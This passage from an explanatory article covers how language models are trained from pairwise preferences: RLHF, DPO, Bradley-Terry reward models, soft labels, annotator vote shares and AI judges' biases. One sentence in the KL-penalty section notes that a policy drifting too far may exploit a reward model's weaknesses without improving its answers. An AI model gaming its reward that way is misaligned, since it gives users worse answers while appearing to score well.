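# Learning from preference probabilities instead of binary choices when training language models

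## How comparisons between responses are used to train a language model

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. This stage follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers that people have written. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such answers are expensive to collect, and that for qualities like tone or politeness there is no single correct answer to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

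The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups who independently proposed in 2011 to train agents from comparisons between behaviours instead of numerical rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labellers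 preferred the smallest InstructGPT's responses to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

### One prompt, two responses

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and one of their examples illustrates the whole procedure. A 20-year-old man asks for tips before a first date with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. They are going to cycle to the beach. This post is the prompt, x. The language model is the policy, written π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it produces the response y to that prompt.

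Of the two candidate summaries, the man wrote Summary A himself, and a model with only supervised fine-tuning wrote Summary B. Summary A mentions that he is coming out of a three-year relationship and is terrified, while Summary B mentions the girl he met a few days ago. Both end by asking what to bring and what to do. It isn't obvious which is better, and that is fairly typical. In the training data that Stiennon and colleagues collected, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random.

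A labeller now compares the two. In this project, labellers first wrote down what they took each summary to mean without seeing the post, then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary beat the other. If a labeller leans slightly towards B, the training loss uses only the post, the winner (B) and the loser (A), and ignores how slight the preference was. Usually only one person labelled each pair. Stiennon and colleagues knew that taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they preferred to cover more pairs. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

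The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that gives each single response a numerical score r(x, y). Developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, remove its output layer and put in a layer that produces one number. To connect scores with comparisons they assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that B beats A is σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Writing y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser, the loss on one comparison is

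loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

If the reward model scores B 0.85 above A, it gives B a 70% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.36. If it scores B 0.85 below A, it gives B a 30% chance and the loss is 1.20. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over tens of thousands of such triples. The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

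### Raising the reward under a penalty

With the reward model in hand, no further human judgement is needed for each update. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ]

- E is an average. It runs over prompts x from a dataset and, in the first term, over responses y that the policy π itself generates.
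- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the response.
- π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning.
- KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a given prompt it is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part.
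- β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the reference policy.

The second term is the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use it to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. Staying close matters because the reward model is only a fitted approximation. Liu and colleagues write that a policy that drifts too far may exploit the reward model's weaknesses without really improving its answers.

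The objective has stayed the same since. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it in the same form and adds that programmers usually apply the score once, at the end of the response, and the penalty at each token. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in a single update.

The strength of the penalty depends on β, which Stiennon and colleagues set to 0.05 in their main runs. At that setting, a response that the new policy produces a hundred times as often as the reference policy incurs a penalty of 0.05 × log 100, or about 0.23. On the reward model's scale, a lead of 0.23 corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons, so a modest preference can offset the penalty for a large change in behaviour.

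The exact solution of the objective makes the same point more sharply. For a fixed reward function the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often, and B scores 0.85 higher, a 70% preference. With β = 1 the best policy produces B in 70% of the cases where it produces either one. With β = 0.05 it produces B about 24 million times as often as A. PPO only approximates this optimum. Still, a reward model that estimates a preference at exactly 70% does not lead to a policy that splits its answers 70 to 30, unless β happens to have the right value.

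Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. The solution above gives the best policy for any reward function. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearrange it to give a reward function for which any given policy is best: r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting this reward into the reward model's loss gives a loss on the policy itself: −log σ( β log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] ). Training then resembles ordinary classification on a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy generates no new text. The loss has no explicit KL term, but π_ref still imposes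 the constraint, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. DPO also keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF with PPO.

### The label and the model are separate choices

RLHF and DPO, as described so far, make two simplifications. They record only which response won each comparison, and they assume that one score per response accounts for all the comparisons. Developers can drop either simplification without the other, though discussions of "preference probabilities" often don't separate the two.

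The first simplification is the hard label, which records only which response won. A soft label gives an estimate of the preference probability P(y ≻ y' | x), the chance that response y beats response y' for prompt x. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) suggests estimating it by averaging votes, so if seven people in ten pick B, the label is 0.7. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) likewise trains on the observed fraction of annotators who prefer each response. The estimate can also come from an AI judge, a language model prompted to compare two responses. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked such a judge to answer "1" or "2" and took the probabilities it gave to those two tokens. They then repeated the question with the responses in the opposite order and averaged the results.

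Soft labels are not a new idea. Christiano and colleagues already stored each judgement as a distribution over the two clips, with a tie entered as half and half. On the other hand, a graded rating form does not by itself produce soft labels. The nine-point confidence ratings in the summarisation project never reached the loss. In *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's model of that name, annotators could answer "much better" or "slightly better", and the evaluators then merged both into a plain win. (They found that using the full scale left the ranking of models unchanged.)

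The second simplification is that a Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response a single score, which limits the probabilities it can assign to pairs. If it puts A at 70% against B, and B at 70% against a third summary C, it must put A at 84% against C. A general preference model takes both responses as input and returns a probability for the pair, so it can put A against C at 84%, 50% or 30%. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a general preference model and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. A preference probability p strictly between 0 and 1 has log-odds log(p / (1 − p)). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe Bradley-Terry as the special case in which the log-odds for every pair equal the difference between the two responses' scores.

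| | One score per response | Free to give any pair any probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard labels | Ouyang and colleagues: human rankings, split into winners and losers, train a reward model | Munos and colleagues: individual human choices train a model that takes both responses |
| Soft labels | Lee and colleagues: an AI judge's probabilities train a reward model | Nearest case, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards*: annotator fractions train an ensemble of reward models |

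A model can learn preference probabilities from hard labels, which record only which response won. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 70 pick B, giving 100 hard labels. A model that gives B the probability p has an average loss of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p) on them. The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 0.76 at p = 0.9, with its minimum exactly at 0.7. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes one annotator's label as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Munos and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training a general preference model on hard labels recovers the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. Real datasets mostly have one label per pair, so a model has to estimate this probability from similar pairs, and how well it does so depends on how many there are.

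Changing the model also doesn't require new labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses winner-and-loser pairs to train a Bradley-Terry scorer and, as an alternative, a model that compares both responses jointly. The practical difference was that putting two responses in one input made more training pairs exceed the length limit, and these had to be discarded. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) fine-tunes a 2.8-billion-parameter model to output "A" or "B", then treats its output as a probability, averaged over both orders of the responses. That model picked the right winner in 68.8% of held-out comparisons.

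The reverse combination, soft labels with a Bradley-Terry model, needs only a small change to the loss. Write p̂ for the soft label and Δ for the gap between the two scores. The loss becomes

loss = −p̂ log σ(Δ) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−Δ)

For p̂ = 0.7, the loss is smallest when the gap is 0.85. With a single hard label, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. Lee and colleagues trained their reward model on soft labels, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those of the supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. They were evenly split when comparing the two policies directly. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of soft labels, because the labels also came from a different source.

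Even with soft labels, a Bradley-Terry model must still give each response a single score. Suppose the labels give a probability of 0.7 each to preferring summary A over B, B over C, and C over A. The model fits these labels best by giving all three summaries the same score and predicting 50% for every pair, however accurate the labels are. A general preference model could fit all three labels, and it can in principle be trained on soft labels with the same loss.

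Clear examples of that last combination are harder to find. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* goes partway, by checking the predictions of an ensemble of reward models against the observed fractions of annotators who preferred each response. Averaging the predictions of several score models can produce some loops that no single score model could, but not all loops. With three responses, each can beat the next at most two thirds of the time, so averaging still could not produce the 70% loop above.

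## What a preference probability means and how it is estimated

Suppose the preference probability P(y ≻ y' | x) is 0.7 for summary B over summary A of the first-date post. The notation does not specify what varies between comparisons, and researchers interpret the 0.7 in three ways.

A preference probability is most often the share of a population that prefers one response to another, so a probability of 0.7 for B means that 70 people in a hundred prefer B. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that an annotator drawn at random from the population prefers B. Munos and colleagues interpret it the same way, as do *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The last two papers use the fraction of annotators who prefer each response.

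The 0.7 could also describe one person's consistency, meaning that she would pick B seven times in ten if asked many times. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) checked this kind of consistency by having ten participants repeat their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. Choices they had marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

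If person h picks B with probability p_h, the population's preference probability is the average of p_h over everyone. It is 0.7 if 70% of people always pick B and the rest always pick A, and also if everyone picks B 70% of the time. In either case, two different people would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The cases can be distinguished only by asking the same person the same question more than once. Two of her answers would always match in the first case, but would match 58% of the time in the second. Preference datasets seldom include such repeats, so their vote shares mix disagreement between people with inconsistency in each person's own answers. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't separate the two either. Its usual derivation, which Fang and colleagues set out, adds random noise to each response's score and picks the response with the higher total. The formula is the same whether the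 noise comes from variation in one person's judgments or from differences between people.

On the third reading, 0.7 is a judge's confidence that B is better. A judge can be unsure about a pair even when every person would agree on it. Lee and colleagues trained on such confidences, which they took from an AI judge's token probabilities. Some work measures the label in a way that doesn't match its definition. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* introduces soft labels because preferences vary between individuals, but its experiments take them from a language model, PaLM 2-L.

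### Counting votes

Averaging n independent votes gives an estimate that is right in expectation and, for a true probability p, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.7 the figures are:

| Votes per pair | Majority picks the wrong side | Standard error of the vote share | All votes agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.0% | 0.46 | 100% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 0.26 | 37.0% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 0.20 | 17.1% |
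| 9 | 9.9% | 0.15 | 4.0% |

If 30% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the majority of three votes is wrong with probability 0.216, because A gets all three votes with probability 0.3³ = 0.027 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.189. The vote share is also imprecise. It can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the votes are unanimous more than a third of the time despite the 70–30 split. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 84 votes, so a soft label from three or four annotators is a very noisy estimate for any single pair.

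Estimating a preference probability from annotators' votes also requires deciding how to count ties. The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 comparisons with four annotations each. *ResponseRank* (2025) filtered the data by length and found that about 26% of the remaining annotations were ties. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side, while *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* leaves ties out. If one annotator picks B and three call it a tie, B's label is 0.625 under the first rule and 1 under the second.

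A vote share also depends on who voted. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts label each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, and gave different labels on 23.6% when ties count as a label. When the groups choose opposite winners, the pooled vote share is 0.5 only because each group has the same number of annotators. Fang and colleagues discard pairs with a label of exactly 0.5, so they would exclude these pairs from training. Jha found that the choice of group did not change the ranking of the six models in MultiPref, because many of the differences cancel in an average over thousands of pairs. A reward model trained on the individual labels does not benefit from this averaging.

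### What the datasets contain

Split votes are common in the raw data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, excluding those where no annotator had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset with three to five annotators per pair. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Most of the disagreements they examined came from factors such as length, format or an underspecified prompt, which suggests that not every dissenting vote is a mistake.

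Published versions of such datasets can show much more agreement than the raw ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used up to five annotators per sample and kept the three ratings that agreed most. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) did the same with direct comparisons, which annotators rated from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better), with no option for a tie. It then dropped the 10% of tasks whose three closest ratings still spanned more than two points, and averaged and rounded the ratings for the rest. It also excluded from training the 22% of samples whose average rounded to 0, typically from ratings such as −1, −1 and +1. Agreement, measured by a weighted version of Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.489 in the raw ratings to 0.878.

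Keeping only the three most similar of five ratings may be sensible when training a reward model that needs clear winners, but it makes the data unsuitable for estimating preference probabilities. If the ratings were binary votes, the three kept would always be unanimous. Graded ratings reduce this effect because −1 and +1 count as close, but the procedure still removes disagreement before anyone computes a vote share.

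*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a successor with 40,476 samples, uses the same scale and similar filtering. Its overall ratings cluster near −2 and +2 for general, science and coding prompts, but near 0 for multilingual prompts. One company recruited the annotators for the first three kinds of prompt, and another recruited those for the multilingual prompts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first company's annotators had learned to give stronger judgements, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

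### Turning graded ratings into probabilities

This difference between companies makes it hard to convert ratings into probabilities. A rating of "slightly better" describes the size of a difference, and the scale doesn't specify whether that corresponds to a probability of 0.55 or 0.75. If one company's annotators say "better" where another's say "slightly better", a single conversion rule will give different probabilities for the same preference. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues avoid the conversion by using the ratings as margins or weights in the reward model's loss.

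Ratings carry some information about how reliable a choice is, as the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* indicate. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests for the same pattern between people by holding out one HelpSteer3 annotator's vote and checking whether the strength of the others' preference predicts its direction. Over 57,566 votes, the correlation was 0.30. In a smaller partition, the held-out vote always matched when the others' preference was of middle or high strength. But the test covers only cases where the remaining annotators agreed on a direction, and much of the result is guaranteed because the dataset excludes samples whose ratings differ by more than two points. If one of three retained annotators gave +2, neither of the others can have given a negative rating. A rule for converting ratings to probabilities would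 need to be fitted to unfiltered votes, separately for each pool of annotators.

### Asking an AI judge in both orders

An AI judge is much cheaper than a panel. Its probability for B comes from the scores (logits) z_A and z_B that the model gives to the two possible answers:

p = e^(z_B) / ( e^(z_A) + e^(z_B) )

A judge model's preference probability depends heavily on which response comes first. Jha had three open-weight judges compare MultiPref pairs in both orders, and the judges reversed their verdicts on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of items. Humans show a much weaker tendency, if any. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues report that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, but part of this gap may be because stronger models wrote more of the second responses.

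The standard remedy, which Lee and colleagues used, is to average the judge's probabilities over both orders. If the judge gives B 0.9 when B comes second and 0.5 when B comes first, the soft label is 0.7. Averaging treats the two positions equally, but it doesn't fully remove the bias. For example, if the judge's log-odds for B would be 0.85 without a position effect, the unbiased probability is 0.7. If coming second adds 2 to the log-odds and coming first subtracts 2, the judge's probabilities are 0.945 and 0.24, which average to 0.59. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers 0.85, and therefore 0.7. Real position effects may not be this regular, but averaging a strongly biased judge's probabilities tends to produce labels too close to 0.5, which can be mistaken for human ambivalence.

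Li and colleagues measure the problem by adding the judge's probability for B in one order to its probability for A in the other. The sum should be 1. For Qwen-2.5-7B it was off by 0.34 on average, and for Gemma-2-9B by 0.19. Training the judges to predict vote shares cut both figures to about 0.10. Output format also affects judgments. When Jha changed only the format, from a structured object to a single constrained token, the same judge gave the same answer on just 47.2% of 500 items.

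### How close AI judges come to human vote shares

A judge is calibrated if the responses to which it gives a 0.7 probability of being preferred get 70% of the votes on average. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. Gemma-2-9B's token probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.116 against the vote shares, which is a typical error of 0.34. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one constant fitted on separate data, lowered the mean squared error to 0.084. Their best training method reached 0.076, which is still a typical error of 0.28. Sampling noise in ten votes can explain at most 0.025 of that 0.076, so most of the error comes from the judge.

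The votes in that test came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered under randomly chosen personas. The test does not show how well such personas represent a human population. Li and colleagues also used human annotations, but they scored the judges against the majority of three experts. This measures whether a judge picks the response that most of the experts preferred, but not whether 70% of people prefer a response when the judge gives it a probability of 0.7.

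The evidence from human votes is more indirect. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge compared arguments for persuasiveness, and its choices correlated at 0.49 with the share of people who preferred each argument. It matched the human majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. Because the judge gave choices rather than probabilities, these results show that it tends to agree with larger majorities, but not that it can estimate how large they are.

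Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, compared probabilities with human vote shares for classifying texts rather than choosing between responses. They asked three language models to state a probability for each category. On two datasets, all three models' probabilities were closer to the human vote distribution than the same models' top choices were. For Claude Sonnet 5 on news sentences, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.130 with probabilities and 0.259 with top choices. But a top choice counts as 100% certainty, so almost any sensible hedging would be closer to the human votes where people disagree. The result is therefore a reason to keep a judge's probabilities, but it doesn't show that they accurately estimate human vote shares.

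An AI judge may also match one group of people better than another. All three judges in Jha's study agreed more often with MultiPref's crowdworkers than with its experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. To treat a judge's 0.7 as 70% of some population, researchers need to check it against a sample of votes from that population.

### Using a reward model's margin

If a reward model already exists, σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)) gives a soft label with almost no extra work. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* lists this as another source of soft labels and notes that earlier work put such reward margins into DPO-style losses. Because the reward model gives each response a single score, these labels can't reveal a preference loop (A over B, B over C, C over A), even if the annotators have one.

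Reward models can also be overconfident. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, a strong 27-billion-parameter reward model, on MultiPref. The model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.84 when no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and 0.76 when most annotators had called a tie. The minimum possible value is 0.5, since the probability is always for the higher-scored response, but 0.76 is well above that. The overconfidence comes partly from how developers usually prepare the votes for training.

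### Why the majority loses information and single votes do not

Suppose a pair has m votes v_1, …, v_m, each 1 for B or 0 for A, with average v̄. A model gives B the probability q. Its cross-entropy loss on one vote is

−v_j log q − (1 − v_j) log(1 − q)

The vote enters only as a multiplier, so averaging over the m votes simply replaces v_j with v̄:

(1/m) Σ_j [ −v_j log q − (1 − v_j) log(1 − q) ] = −v̄ log q − (1 − v̄) log(1 − q)

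The right-hand side is the loss on the soft label v̄. Training on every vote is therefore the same as training on the vote share, provided each pair has the same total weight. If training instead draws one of the votes at random each time, the two losses are equal in expectation. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this for any number of categories. They also show that the gradients match on average, and that random drawing adds noise which is largest where annotators disagree most. (Some losses designed for soft labels put the label inside the logarithm, and for them the equality fails.)

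Taking the majority vote, by contrast, can distort the learned probability. Suppose a dataset contains many similar pairs, each with three votes and a true probability of 0.7 that B is preferred. The majority favours B in 78.4% of them, so a model that fits the majority labels perfectly learns 0.784. With five votes per pair it learns 0.837, and with nine, 0.901. Adding annotators therefore makes the majority's choice more reliable but moves the learned probability further from 0.7.

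Experiments with reward models give similar results. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, once on majority labels and once on every vote. Training on every vote lowered the average probability for the favoured response from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most annotators had called ties, and from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs with high agreement. The model became less confident on both kinds of pair and no better at identifying ties. Fang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, with either majority labels or vote shares. On a separate benchmark, PPE-P, accuracy was similar (59.9% with majority labels and 60.4% with vote shares), but vote shares reduced the cross-entropy from 0.911 to 0.663. Always answering 50% would score 0.693, so the majority-trained model's probabilities were worse than that baseline and the other model's were only slightly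 better. Vote shares can also lower accuracy: for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, they reduced it from 58.6% to 44.7% on another benchmark, RewardBench.

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared training on majority labels with training on vote shares, using tasks outside preference learning. They trained small classifiers on fixed features for three tasks: logical inference between sentences, politeness ratings and ambiguous photographs. Over ten random seeds, training on vote shares reduced the KL divergence from the annotators' distribution by 13%, 16% and 32%. (The abstract gives an average of 32%, but these reductions average about 20%.) Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the inference task and didn't change significantly on the others. Because the hard labels were majority votes, the gains show the effect of discarding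 minority votes and aren't evidence against training on individual votes.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh isolated the effect of the label's form by training the same image classifier from scratch on 10,000 photographs with many human labels each, changing only how it received the votes. With the full set of votes, soft labels gave a test loss of 0.510 and random drawing gave 0.505, a difference well within the noise over ten seeds. Majority labels gave 0.728. With only five votes per image, random drawing did somewhat better than soft labels (0.560 against 0.586). Hard votes came out ahead in all 12 combinations of method and number of votes, though with five seeds per setting, no single comparison was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

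One of their checks matters for preference data, where a pair often has a single fixed vote. Drawing a new vote for each image in every pass through the data gave a loss of 0.503. Keeping each drawn vote for 50 passes raised the loss to 0.669, nearly as high as with the majority vote. The equality holds for the loss averaged over votes, but a network that sees the same vote repeatedly can memorise it. Reward models usually train for only a pass or two, which should limit this effect, but the experiment didn't include them.

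Another question is whether to collect more votes per pair or label more pairs. Li and colleagues compared two ways of distributing 50,000 votes: ten on each of 5,000 prompts, or one on each of 50,000. They trained judges on the averaged votes by supervised fine-tuning, and on the single votes by reinforcement learning, with a reward that is highest on average when the judge states the true probability. For Gemma-2-9B, the error was 0.076 with single votes and 0.097 with averaged votes. Li and colleagues credit the wider range of prompts, but the training method also changed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from spreading the votes.

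## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes and what it recovers when the assumption fails

Standard RLHF and DPO both fit preference probabilities with the Bradley-Terry model. Even perfectly estimated probabilities lose information at this step unless they have the form that the model requires. For a fixed prompt, which the notation here leaves out, that form is

P(A ≻ B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ) = s_A / ( s_A + s_B ),  where s_A = e^(r(A))

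The positive number s_A is the strength of response A. If A has twice B's strength, it wins two comparisons in three.

### Where the formula comes from

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two things forms an impression of each, with normally distributed noise, and picks the one with the stronger impression. Soon afterwards Ernst Zermelo published the formula above as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace this history in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* and collect more than twenty derivations.

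Thurstone's picture also leads to the formula if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail. Suppose the impression of A is r(A) plus Gumbel noise. It then falls below x with probability F_A(x) = exp(−s_A e^(−x)), and its density f_A is the derivative of F_A. A wins when the impression of B falls below that of A, so

P(A ≻ B) = ∫ F_B(x) f_A(x) dx = ∫ s_A e^(−x) exp( −(s_A + s_B) e^(−x) ) dx = s_A / ( s_A + s_B )

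Replacing the factor s_A in front with s_A + s_B turns the integrand into a Gumbel density, which integrates to 1, so the original integral is s_A / (s_A + s_B).

Hamilton and colleagues take one reason for choosing Gumbel noise from work of the 1960s. If an impression is the largest of many small stimuli, its noise is typically Gumbel, whereas if it is their average, the noise is normal. The choice makes little practical difference. When A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.7 each, A beats C with probability 0.845 under Gumbel noise and 0.853 under normal noise. Both versions also make a much stronger assumption, that the noise is independent from one response to the next. Annotators who dislike long summaries will mark down every long summary they see, and shared tastes like this can produce probabilities that no set of scores reproduces.

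### Testing whether scores can fit

Under the formula, the log-odds of A beating B are r(A) − r(B). When two such differences are added along a chain, the middle score cancels:

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) = log-odds(A over C)

This gives an exact test of whether scores can reproduce all the probabilities. If every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the equation holds for every three responses, such scores exist. One way to construct them is to choose any response as a reference, score it 0, and score every other response by its log-odds of beating the reference. The equation then guarantees that score differences match the log-odds for all remaining pairs. Hamilton and colleagues also give the condition as a product rule, in which the loop "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" has the same probability as the reverse loop.

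The test is demanding because the model has few free parameters. For n responses, it has n − 1, since only differences between scores matter, but it must fit n(n − 1)/2 separate pairwise probabilities (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). With three responses, there are two parameters for three probabilities. With nine, the number InstructGPT's labellers sometimes ranked, there are eight parameters for 36 probabilities.

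A consistent ordering isn't enough to pass. Suppose people prefer summary A to B at 0.7 and B to C at 0.7, but A to C at only 0.6. The majorities agree on the order A, B, C, and there is no loop. Additivity, however, requires 0.845 for A against C. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the best-fitting scores are 0.417 for A, 0 for B and −0.417 for C, which give

| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability |
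| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The fit preserves the ranking but turns the weakest preference into the strongest. The original probabilities also violate a weaker condition called strong stochastic transitivity, under which A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Even meeting this condition does not guarantee an accurate fit. If all three probabilities are 0.7, the condition holds, but the fitted values are 0.64 for A over B, 0.64 for B over C and 0.76 for A over C.

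Preference data seldom allow this test directly, because it needs good probability estimates for all three pairs among the same three responses, and many datasets have only two responses per prompt. With two responses there is one probability and one score difference, so some pair of scores always fits. The Bradley-Terry restriction matters later, when the reward model scores additional responses that the policy generates to the same prompt. Statisticians have formal tests for data with repeated comparisons, such as the one in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024).

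### What training finds when no scores fit

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the dataset instead of assuming that scores exist. For any pair, let p be the proportion of its records in which y beats y', and let q be the probability that the fitted scores give. The average loss on that pair splits into two parts:

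−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the true preference, which no choice of scores can change. The second part is the KL divergence, here p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which vanishes only when q = p. Over the whole dataset, then,

average loss = constant + Σ over pairs of w(y, y') · KL( p(y, y') ‖ q(y, y') )

where w(y, y') is the pair's share of all comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues call this a KL projection: of all the probability tables that scores can produce, training finds the one closest to the true table, and frequent pairs count for more. If the true table passes the additivity test, every KL term can reach zero and the weights have no effect. If it fails, some error is unavoidable, and the weights determine which pairs absorb it.

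Such a failure is hard to detect from the loss. In the 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 example, a model that predicted the true probabilities would have an average loss of 0.632, while the best Bradley-Terry fit has an average loss of 0.652. A developer who sees only the 0.652 cannot tell that 0.632 was possible.

More data doesn't solve the problem either, as Pukdee and colleagues show in a simulation with 16 items. They altered a set of probabilities that obeyed the Bradley-Terry model so that it no longer did, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. They then trained small neural networks on samples from each version. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 on the original version, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 on the altered one. The error in the scores shrank in both cases, but no Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce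 the altered probabilities exactly.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) derives the same kind of weighted projection for DPO. In that paper, the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the error arises instead because the policy network isn't flexible enough to represent the reward function behind them. The result again depends on how often each pair appears in the data. It can reverse a preference and even leave the policy with a lower average reward than the reference policy.

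### A way of collecting data that makes the model exact

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a case in which the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose that for each prompt the winner comes from one distribution, p₊, and the loser comes independently from another, p₋. The odds of finding y as the winner over y' rather than the reverse are then

p₊(y) p₋(y') / ( p₊(y') p₋(y) )

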